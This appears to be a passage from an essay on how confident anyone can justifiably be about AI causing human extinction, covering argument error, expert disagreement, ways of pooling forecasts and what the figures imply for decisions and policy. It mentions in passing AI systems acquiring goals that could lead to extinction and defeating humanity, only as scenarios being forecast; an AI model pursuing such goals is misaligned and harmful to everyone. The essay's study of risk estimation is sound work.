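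They also disagree about ordinary training. Evolution failed to make humans care about having as many descendants as possible, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks companies can avoid a similar failure because trainers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. Harms agrees that planning is an important advantage, but doubts companies will use it well enough. He imagines a digital copy of a person who has edited herself to want only accounting work. Practically no AI system has been trained in how to treat such a being, just as evolution never prepared humans for contraception.

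Some of these objections change the result substantially. If better methods have a 30 percent chance of working after ordinary training has failed, rather than 70 percent, and a near miss leads to a shutdown one time in three, the risk rises from 2.6 percent to about 10 percent. That is still far below 99.9 percent, because each of the five ways out has at least a 10 percent chance of working.

Harms doesn't defend 99.9 percent either. He complains that Bentham's Bulldog wrongly attributed that figure to Yudkowsky and Soares. He guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99 percent sure of an existential catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, but adds that Yudkowsky doesn't endorse any such number. Harms thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5 percent if superintelligence is built must be overconfident or uninformed.

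He would replace the five steps with two questions: whether people will build superintelligence, and whether things will turn out fine if they do. This removes most of the opportunity to lower the final probability by adding steps. But someone who is 99.9 percent sure of doom once superintelligence exists can give a good outcome a chance of at most 1 in 1,000. That chance has to cover easy alignment, difficult alignment that succeeds in time, and every way an AI might fail to defeat humanity.

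## How much should possible error and disagreement lower the number?

That 1 in 1,000 also has to include the chance that the argument for doom is mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed how to allow for such mistakes. The paper discussed calculations that put the chance of a particle collider destroying the Earth near zero, but its method works for any extreme probability.

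### What an argument's own probability leaves out

When scientists calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, they assume that their argument is sound. Everyone else needs to know the chance without that assumption. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. If X happens, the argument is either sound or unsound, so the chance of X is the chance that X happens and the argument is sound, plus the chance that X happens and it isn't. Each of those is a product of two probabilities:

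P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The scientists calculated P(X | A), the chance of X if the argument is sound. P(X | not A) is the chance of X if the argument is unsound, which is roughly the chance one would give X if nobody had made the argument.

Suppose the report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the report is flawed. As Ord and colleagues point out, the total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible flaw.

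An argument might conclude that superintelligence has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying humanity. If the argument is 90 percent likely to be sound, and the chance of doom is 30 percent if it isn't, the overall chance is 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 93 percent. This lowers the odds from 999:1 to about 13:1. The same correction raises very low estimates, as the table shows, again using 30 percent for the case where the argument is unsound.

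| Chance that the argument is sound | Chance of doom if the argument gives 99.9% | Chance of doom if the argument gives 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 15% |
| 90% | 93% | 3.1% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.83% | 0.13% |

Moderate estimates hardly change. If an argument gives 40 percent and is 90 percent likely to be sound, the total is 39 percent.

With this fallback, a person can end up at 99.9 percent only if their argument gives a higher number. Even if the argument would make doom certain, each 1 percent chance of a flaw lowers the total by 0.7 percentage points, so the chance of a flaw has to be less than about 1 in 700.

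### How often expert arguments fail

Nobody has measured how often arguments about superintelligence fail, but Ord and colleagues collected error rates for other expert work. Biomedical journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000. The researchers who counted these retractions estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 percent of the time, although they know that a mistake can kill. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, but these were mostly rounding or copying mistakes, and many probably didn't change the conclusions.

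Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case at hand, and a calculation. The argument is reliable only if all three are good enough for the purpose. If each has a 97 percent chance of being good enough, given that the ones before it are, the whole argument has only about a 91 percent chance of being reliable.

All three kinds of failure have happened. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory failed because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric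 ones.

Most arguments about superintelligence are more exposed to Kelvin's kind of mistake than to slips in calculation, because they involve little arithmetic and nobody has a tested theory of how such a machine would behave. A flaw rate of 1 in 700 is near the low end of the range estimated for biomedical papers, whose claims can at least be checked against data. It is hard to see why an argument about a machine that doesn't exist should be that reliable.

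### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists have had to publicly defend a claim that something was extremely likely to be safe. Around 1999, before a collider called RHIC started up near New York, some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. A 1999 analysis based on this observation put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

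That analysis needed about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would find themselves on one even if collisions destroyed most planets. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence that collisions are safe than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with evidence about when planets formed, and their new limit was lower than the old one, at less than one in a trillion per year.

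The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) changed more often. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might. In 2003, a group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, replied that any such black hole would evaporate at once, but the next year a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation questioned whether it would. CERN then commissioned more work, which led to a long paper by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano in 2008.

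Their paper gives three arguments that tiny black holes don't endanger the Earth. First, several physical theories imply that they evaporate. Second, if they don't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and the ones that cosmic rays create would have come to rest inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. Third, if black holes can be both stable and uncharged, either they grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or they would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The Earth would be in danger only if all three arguments failed.

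Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still wanted more evidence. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the chance of disaster has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument must be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had given a good reason to believe it was that low.

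They may have been too strict about the fallback. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and physicists who found flaws in earlier versions kept reaching the same conclusion. Johnson finds this less comforting, and quotes John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports, as calling the reviews "a foregone conclusion". Someone who keeps a belief after the argument for it fails either has other good reasons or wants it to be true. The same goes for people who keep the same estimate of doom, high or low, however many of their arguments fail.

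### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point with an election in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). Suppose a statistical model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That is the confidence inside the argument. Confidence outside the argument should be much lower, because programmers write faulty code, and staff put the wrong candidate's name beside a number, far more often than once in a billion times. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King call confusing the two the Viniar fallacy, after a former finance chief of Goldman Sachs who described the start of the 2007 financial crisis as a "25 standard deviation event". Such an event is practically impossible if the model is right, so seeing one is excellent evidence that the model is wrong.

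Alexander argues that evidence moved the estimate away from its starting point, here 50 percent, so any weakness in the evidence moves it back. This is his answer to the objection that an error could just as easily have made the figure too low. If the only source for the billion-to-one figure were a man who said he had heard it from an angel, nobody would treat it as equally likely to be too high or too low.

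Doubt about an argument doesn't always move an extreme probability toward 50 percent, because the starting probability may itself be extreme. A ticket in a lottery with a billion players starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. A mistake about how the lottery works is no more likely to favour that ticket than any other, so allowing for one doesn't change the ticket's chance.

People disagree about the fallback for superintelligence, meaning the probability of doom they would assign if the argument for it were unsound. Someone who starts from humanity's long survival might choose 1 percent, and someone who starts from what happened to animals that met more intelligent ones might choose 90 percent. If an argument for 99.9 percent doom is 90 percent likely to be sound, the result is about 90 percent with the first fallback and 98.9 percent with the second. With a fallback of 90 percent,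 an argument that makes doom certain needs only a 99 percent chance of being sound to yield 99.9 percent. A person can therefore be nearly certain without a nearly flawless argument, but only if they were already very pessimistic, and they would have to justify that pessimism separately.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests expressing ignorance as a range rather than a single number. If one face of a die is known to have a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. One can likewise let the fallback, the probability of doom if an argument is unsound, be anything from 0 to 100 percent. An argument for 99.9 percent doom that is 90 percent likely to be sound then supports a range from 89.9 to 99.9 percent, and an equally reliable argument for 0.1 percent supports a range from 0.09 to 10.1 percent. Both original figures are about as extreme as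 their ranges allow.

Alexander also points out that an argument with a 99 percent chance of being sound can lower a probability estimate by at most a factor of about 100. Someone who would otherwise put the risk of doom at 10 percent can't use such an argument to get below about 0.1 percent. LeCun's earlier ceiling was 0.01 percent, a tenth of that.

### A thousand equally confident statements

Another way to check extreme confidence is to imagine making many claims with the same confidence and ask how many would be wrong. Yudkowsky once said that he could not make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Alexander applies the test to a creationist who put the odds that God created the first cell at 10 to the power 4,478,296 to one. Someone who had made a claim in every Planck interval (a unit of time far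 shorter than anything physicists can measure) since the Big Bang, and had never been wrong, would have made only about 10 to the power 61 claims.

At 99.9 percent, the test requires only 1,000 statements. A person who is that sure about superintelligence should expect to be able to make that many claims about, for example, the long-term effects of technologies that nobody has built, and get about one wrong. Few people would accept that challenge. Fischhoff's participants failed a much easier version that asked about causes of death.

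komponisto (2010), in *Advancing Certainty*, objects that the test plays on people's imaginations. They picture themselves getting tired after thousands of statements and slipping up, which says nothing about the strength of their evidence. A better picture is a computer that applies one's model of the world to all the cases in a few seconds. Doubts about the model also need reasons. It isn't enough to mention that Kelvin was wrong, because physicists have found his mistake and can avoid it. In the comments, komponisto adds that a belief in some minimum amount of uncertainty is "a belief like any other".

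This reply is fair when there is good reason to trust the model. komponisto's example is a marble statue that waves its arm because all its atoms happen to move the same way at once. Physicists calculate that this is extremely improbable, and it would be absurd to raise that probability to 1 percent because people do badly in trivia experiments. But there are specific reasons to doubt anyone's model of superintelligence. Nobody has tested one, and people who know the subject well have built models that contradict each other. Kelvin could presumably also have said that physicists had learned from their predecessors' mistakes.

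The harder objection is that nobody has said which statements count as equally sure. Anyone can say "this ticket won't win" about each of a million lottery tickets and be wrong at most once. One commenter on komponisto's post answers that each statement should rest on separate reasoning, but another doubts that there are a million different subjects on which anyone could be that sure.

With superintelligence, the choice of which predictions to put on the list can decide the result. An optimist could deny 1,000 old prophecies of the end of the world and never be wrong. A pessimist could do just as well by predicting that a chess program will win each of its next 1,000 games against amateurs. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a 2025 post, says that LessWrong users call such disputes "reference class tennis" and gives Christiano's explanation of why they are hard to settle. Comparing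 a future war with all past wars may overlook what is new about it, but comparing it only with wars between nuclear powers leaves hardly any cases.

Both of these lists are too easy because each repeats one kind of claim that informed people now agree on. A fairer list would consist of claims that informed people still dispute, about things that have never happened. If one person is 99.9 percent sure of a claim on that list and another is 99.9 percent sure of the opposite, one of them is wrong. If every claim had one such pair, people who were that sure would be right exactly half the time.

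### Does the doubt ever end?

If "I might be wrong" lowers 99.9 percent to 93, the same discount should not be applied again to the 93. With the same numbers, each further round would move the estimate a tenth of the way towards the fallback of 30 percent. After twenty rounds it would be below 40 percent, and it would eventually be almost 30 whatever the original argument was, so nobody could learn anything from an argument.

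Counting the same doubt more than once is a mistake. The 10 percent chance that the argument is unsound should already cover every way it could fail, including ways nobody has thought of. The 10 percent may also be wrong, but it could be too high as well as too low. If the chance of a flaw is equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent, the average is still 10 percent, and the total stays at 93 percent because, for a given fallback, it depends only on that average.

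Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10 percent still raises the report's one in a billion a hundredfold, to about one in ten million. They also consider the objection that, by their reasoning, nobody could safely drop a pencil, since no one can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

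Independent arguments for the same conclusion also reduce doubt about it. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 percent. With three arguments, it is 0.1 percent. If each argument would make doom certain if it were sound, and doom would still be 30 percent likely if all three were flawed, the total probability of doom is 99.93 percent. Several good but imperfect arguments could therefore justify extreme confidence.

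But the flaws have to be unrelated. Suppose all three arguments assume that training can't reliably give an AI the goals its makers want, and that this assumption has a 5 percent chance of being false. Then they all fail together at least 5 percent of the time, and the total can't exceed 96.5 percent, no matter how many more arguments with the same assumption are added. Giddings and Mangano avoided much of this problem by designing each defence for the case in which the earlier ones had failed. People who call doom overdetermined, or who list many separate reasons for safety, would likewise need each argument to hold even if the earlier ones failed.

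### When equally informed people disagree

Flaws in one's own argument are hard to find, and other people's conclusions are some of the best evidence of them. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. The first friend has no good reason to trust her own answer more, so she should now think the two answers are about equally likely.

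Some philosophers think people should treat most disagreements between equally informed and careful people this way. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to support them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that, under this theorem, rational people can't disagree if they started with the same probabilities, all know each other's current ones, and all know that everyone is rational. But real people often start with different probabilities, and they seldom know exactly what others believe, let alone that everyone is rational.

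*In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends keeping two numbers. Someone might give a claim an 80 percent chance based on her own reasoning alone, but actually believe it at 60 percent because of what her peers think. The first number is usually more useful to publish, because if everybody published only the second, readers who combined the estimates would count the same opinions several times. Some of the very high and very low figures for AI risk may be first numbers, in which case readers who take them for final judgments will overestimate the forecasters' confidence.

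Other philosophers say that a person may stand by her answer if her reasoning really is better. If the friend had said that each share of an $86 bill was $450, nobody would suggest compromising. But the person who made the mistake usually also thinks she reasoned well. In the restaurant, both can see that a share can't exceed the total, whoever is right about the rest. To dismiss someone's view of superintelligence, one needs a similar sign besides the disagreement itself, such as a contradiction, ignorance of an important argument or a poor record on related questions. Forecasting records don't help much, since accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was unrelated to opinions about long-run risk.

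### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two sides would agree if they listened to each other properly. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. This is the project in which participants looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results, which the team later published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

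The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried group. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

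They all forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics (median) | Worried group (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
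| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small changes in the first two rows had little to do with the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

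Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. They also agreed that very capable AI was likely this century. They disagreed about how long it would take AI to far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues found different starting assumptions behind these differences. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

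A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the result counted heavily against the worried group, because an argument that can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably no exception to the rule that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The commenter added that the superforecasters had less to lose by changing their minds, while people who work on AI safety may be among the most important people in history if they are right. Another commenter pointed out that predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument than saying that nothing like it has ever happened.

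The failure to converge shows less than the first commenter thinks. The organizers chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics also failed to persuade the worried group. Such projects don't reliably change minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent that they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

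Only the sceptics' forecast, 0.12 percent, was extreme. They can give at most a 0.6 percent chance, or 1 in 167, that the worried group's 20 percent is right, because at 0.6 percent that possibility alone would account for their whole forecast. That takes a lot of confidence in their own judgment over that of 11 experts. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure of doom is in a worse position, because she can give at most a 1 in 800 chance that 20 percent is right, and both groups in the project think she is wrong.

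Many of the sceptics were uneasy about their own figures. Several called the risk too high given the stakes, and one described 1 percent as "a high risk". For each group, one of the most informative events would be its own peers changing their minds by 2030. Both sides evidently treat other people's opinions as evidence, at least when those people already agree with them.

### Two ways to average the same disagreement

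An outsider with no view of her own might average the two groups' forecasts, but there is more than one way to do that. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent. The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying them together and taking the square root. Odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 832 give about 1 to 58, a probability of 1.7 percent. The choice of method alone makes the first answer about six times the second.

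The ordinary average makes sense if one group is basically right and the other wrong, and the outsider can't tell which. It is the same as the formula for argument error, with a 50 percent chance that the first group's argument is sound and the second group's estimate as the fallback. The geometric average makes more sense if both groups are interpreting the same evidence and err by similar factors in opposite directions. The adversarial collaboration is closer to the first case, because people disagreed about basic assumptions, and presumably some of those are right and others wrong. An outsider who respects both groups equally should therefore probably end up closer to 10 percent than to 1.7 percent.

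The geometric average is also very sensitive to how many nines or zeros people write down. Suppose we pool LeCun's 0.01 percent with Yampolskiy's estimate as though both were about the same event. The geometric average is 24 percent if we use Altchek's figure of 99.9 percent for Yampolskiy, and 99 percent if we use TechRadar's 99.999999 percent. The ordinary average is about 50 percent either way. A forecast of whether humanity will probably survive shouldn't depend on how many nines a journalist prints, so the geometric average is a poor method for figures stated this loosely.

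### When agreement should make people surer

Both methods give an answer between the two estimates, but sometimes the right answer is outside that range. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, and two doctors run different tests whose errors are unrelated. Each doctor concludes from her test that the chance of disease is 90 percent. Each result multiplies the odds by 9, so together they bring the odds to 81 to 1, or 98.8 percent. A third such result would bring the odds to 729 to 1, which is almost 99.9 percent. If all three doctors had looked at the same test result, the answer would still be 90 percent.

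Independent evidence pushes the combined estimate away from the starting point, which need not be 50 percent. If a patient starts with a 1 percent chance of having a disease and a doctor's test raises it to 10 percent, the test is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds by 11. Two doctors who each get this result from independent tests should together conclude that the chance is 55 percent, although each alone would say 10 percent.

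Pooling forecasts of AI risk could produce a more extreme number than any single forecaster gives. If four people started at even odds, learned entirely different things, and each arrived at 90 percent, their forecasts together could justify more than 99.9 percent. If each arrived at 10 percent instead, their forecasts could justify being equally sure of safety. But people on the same side share so much of their evidence that a thousand of them who all say 90 percent may justify little more than 90 percent.

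## What difference does the exact probability make to decisions?

Someone who puts the chance of doom at 90 percent would often have good reason to do the same thing as someone who puts it at 99.9 percent, and so might someone who puts it at 10 percent. How much the exact figure matters depends on what people can do about the risk and what they would have to give up to do it.

### When 10 percent and 99.9 percent recommend the same act

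Suppose a precaution uses up 1 percent of everything at stake and halves the risk of disaster. It is worth taking if the risk is above 2 percent, because half the risk is then more than 1 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent expects the precaution to save 5 percent of what is at stake, and someone who puts it at 99.9 percent expects it to save almost 50 percent. Both should take the precaution, but someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should not, because they expect it to save only 0.05 percent.

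This decision is the same whether the risk is 10 or 99.9 percent, but it changes between 1 and 3 percent. The median expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the risk at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, so they should disagree about this precaution. They should both accept a precaution that halves the risk but sacrifices 0.1 percent of what is at stake, because it is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.2 percent.

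Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a lot. In 2026 Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute, founded by his fellow Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman, that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. Gowers writes that if they could cut the risk by 0.1 percent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. He must mean percentage points, since 0.1 percent of the world's population is about eight million people. Cutting a 10 percent risk by a thousandth, to 9.99 percent, would save only about 800,000 lives in expectation.

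Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected eight million lives, whether the risk falls from 10 to 9.9 percent or from 99.9 to 99.8 percent. But the starting risk limits how many lives people can hope to save. Someone who puts it at 0.1 percent would have to eliminate it entirely to save eight million.

At the other end of the scale, a precaution that halves a 10 percent risk may do very little about a 99.9 percent risk. If disaster is nearly certain because many things could each cause it, fixing one of them hardly helps. One way to allow for this is to assume that the precaution halves the odds of disaster instead of the probability. It then cuts 10 percent to 5.3 percent, but 99.9 percent only to 99.8 percent. If it still sacrifices 1 percent of what is at stake, it is worthwhile when the risk is between about 2 and 99 percent. It will therefore seem unnecessary to people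 who put the risk at 0.1 percent and futile to people who put it at 99.9 percent, who will want something much bigger, such as a ban.

### Why extreme confidence makes research look pointless

Extra nines in a forecast matter most when people decide whether to keep investigating. Suppose building superintelligence is worth +10 if it goes well and −100 if it doesn't, and not building it is worth 0. Building it is then the better choice only if the risk is below about 9 percent (10 divided by 110).

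A perfect test would show, before anyone builds the system, whether it would be safe. If safety and disaster are equally likely, people shouldn't build without the test. With it, they would build half the time and gain 10 each time, so the test is worth 5 on average. At 99.9 percent risk, the test would show that the system is safe once in a thousand times, so it is worth 0.01. People who put the risk at 0.1 percent would build anyway, and for them the test would prevent a loss of 100 once in a thousand times, so it is worth 0.1.

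| Chance of disaster | Expected value of building | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.99 | build | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 9.89 | build | 0.1 |
| 1% | 8.9 | build | 1 |
| 10% | −1 | don't build | 9 |
| 50% | −45 | don't build | 5 |
| 99% | −98.9 | don't build | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | −99.89 | don't build | 0.01 |

The test is worth the same at a probability of 0.01 percent, LeCun's earlier upper limit, as at 99.9 percent, the figure Altchek reported for Yampolskiy. If the test cost 1, neither man should buy it, though they would then take opposite actions.

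Real tests are also sometimes wrong. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer 2 percent of the time, whether or not the system is safe. Someone who starts with a 50 percent estimate of the risk will build if the system passes, because the risk is then only 2 percent, and will refuse if it fails. The test is worth 3.9 to this person. Someone who starts at 99.9 percent will still see a 95 percent risk after the system passes, and will refuse to build it. Someone who starts at 0.1 percent will see a risk of less than 5 percent even after the system fails, and will build it anyway. The test is worth nothing to either of these two people because neither result would change their decision.

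Near-certainty also makes being able to change one's mind seem less important. A pause, unlike a permanent ban, lets people build later if they learn that it is safe. In this example, the option to build later is worth up to 5 at even odds but only 0.01 at a 99.9 percent chance of doom, so someone nearly certain of doom sees almost no difference between a pause and a ban. Someone nearly certain of safety sees little difference between a system its makers can withdraw and one that anybody can copy and keep.

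Drastic acts can look worthwhile for the same reason. If others are about to build superintelligence, and the only way to stop them does damage worth −50, then at even odds stopping them is worse than letting them build, which has an expected value of −45. At 99.9 percent, stopping them seems to avoid half of the expected loss. A person who says 99.9 percent when the evidence supports only 50 percent would therefore do terrible damage and make the expected outcome worse.

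Underestimating the danger can be an even worse mistake. If the evidence supports a 50 percent chance of disaster, someone who says 99.9 percent and skips a free perfect test gives up 5, while someone who says 0.1 percent and builds without testing gives up 50. The difference is tenfold because we assumed that disaster is ten times as bad as success is good. People who think extinction is worse than that should worry even more about unjustified confidence in safety. Both kinds of confidence usually shrink once people allow for flaws in their own arguments. If that lowers 99.9 percent to 93, the perfect test is worth about 0.7, or 70 times its value at 99.9 percent.

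### Are the estimates good enough for governments?

All of these calculations need a probability to start from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments don't have a usable one for extinction by AI, and that the existing estimates are guesses. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate to large ones, and can use physics to estimate roughly how big an impact would ruin harvests around the world. For extinction by AI, there are no past cases and no tested theory, and nobody can check a forecaster's record.

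Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters more for governments than for anyone else. A government that restricts openly released AI models, for example, has to justify itself to the people and companies that would benefit from them, and it can't do that with a number that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. After Hubinger's post, Shendruk (2026) repeated the case for a wider audience in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and called Hubinger's 10 percent "a hunch with a percent sign". Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She thinks probabilities for rare and unique events can be useful for policy.

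If the estimates are guesses, nobody should be 99.9 percent sure of doom or of safety. But it doesn't follow that restrictions are a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and one reader asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a footnote, saying that the burden of proof is on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't affect how large the danger is.

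The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who had one would be much worse. Price accuses the editors of the journal *Nature* of forgetting this in 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and concentrate on present harms. He sees no reason not to work on both.

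One of his examples is the Challenger disaster. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the shuttle's booster rockets, argued for hours that it should be delayed because the seals could fail in the cold. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to launch "next April". The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's engineers put the chance of catastrophic failure at about one in 100 launches, while the official figure was one in 100,000. If a disaster would be 10,000 times as bad as a delay, and a delay would prevent it, waiting makes sense at one in 100 but not at one in 100,000.

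Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. Even LeCun's estimate of 0.01 percent is 1,000 times that limit. But the right limit also depends on the benefits. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −100, it was 9 percent. For it to be 1 in 10 million, disaster would have to be about 10 million times as bad as success is good, and someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases may not agree that it is. Price's principle is most convincing as a guide to where to direct attention, because studying a risk takes few resources. It helps less in deciding whether a worldwide ban is worthwhile.

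People can also wrongly treat uncertainty as a reason not to worry. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody had foreseen the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody could foresee those of AI, and that society should "take the plunge". Scott Alexander objects in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that this moves from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that would be no reason to relax. Listing 99 other things the aliens might want, such as uranium or converts to their religion, wouldn't show that the chance of an attack is 1 percent.

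Alexander suggests that someone with no information about a claim should give it 50 percent. This has a similar problem, because nobody can consistently give 50 percent each to the aliens attacking, trading and flying past. He is right that ignorance doesn't support confidence in safety, but it doesn't support confidence in doom either.

### Pascal's mugging

If small chances of enormous outcomes matter, a stranger can exploit that. Suppose he asks Ivan for $10 and promises to bring him $100 billion tomorrow. If Ivan gives this a one-in-a-billion chance, his expected return is $100, so he should apparently hand over the money. If Ivan thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth any finite sacrifice.

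Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in arguments about extinction that count everyone who might ever live, because that number can be so large that reducing the risk outweighs everything else. The philosopher Richard Chappell defends a version of this reasoning in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), where he says that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. If there is a 99 percent chance that saving humanity is worth 1 unit and a 1 percent chance that it is worth a million, its expected value is just over 10,000 units. Showing that the higher value is unlikely therefore isn't enough to dismiss it.

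The philosopher David Thorstad uses the name "nontrivial probability gambit" for giving a high-stakes claim a probability such as 1 percent without arguing for it. He criticizes its use to defend the "time of perils" hypothesis, which some arguments for giving priority to the far future rely on. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that the risk of extinction is very high this century, will soon fall at least ten-thousandfold, and will stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, thinks that people should argue for such a claim before giving it even 1 percent. Anybody can invent high-stakes possibilities, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols forever. At most a hundred mutually exclusive futures can have a probability of 1 percent each, and there are far more than a hundred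 possible futures. If an argument needs three independent claims to be true, and each has a 1 percent probability, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

In a comment on Thorstad's post, Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works and that his 1 percent was only an illustration. He thought Thorstad had earlier written as if calling the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive" were enough to set it aside. Chappell also finds the endless carols far less credible than the time of perils. Thorstad's and Chappell's positions are compatible, because a claim that is probably false can still be important, and someone who gives it a 1 percent chance should still explain why.

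However, the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on the far future. A 0.1 percent risk already means about eight million expected deaths among people alive today. That probability is also too high to ignore under any of the three proposed cutoffs Thorstad lists: the Marquis de Condorcet's of around 1 in 100,000, Émile Borel's of 1 in a million, and Bradley Monton's of 1 in 2 quadrillion. Even LeCun's 0.01 percent is ten times the highest of these. Price makes the same point when he answers the objection that his principle would forbid almost everything.

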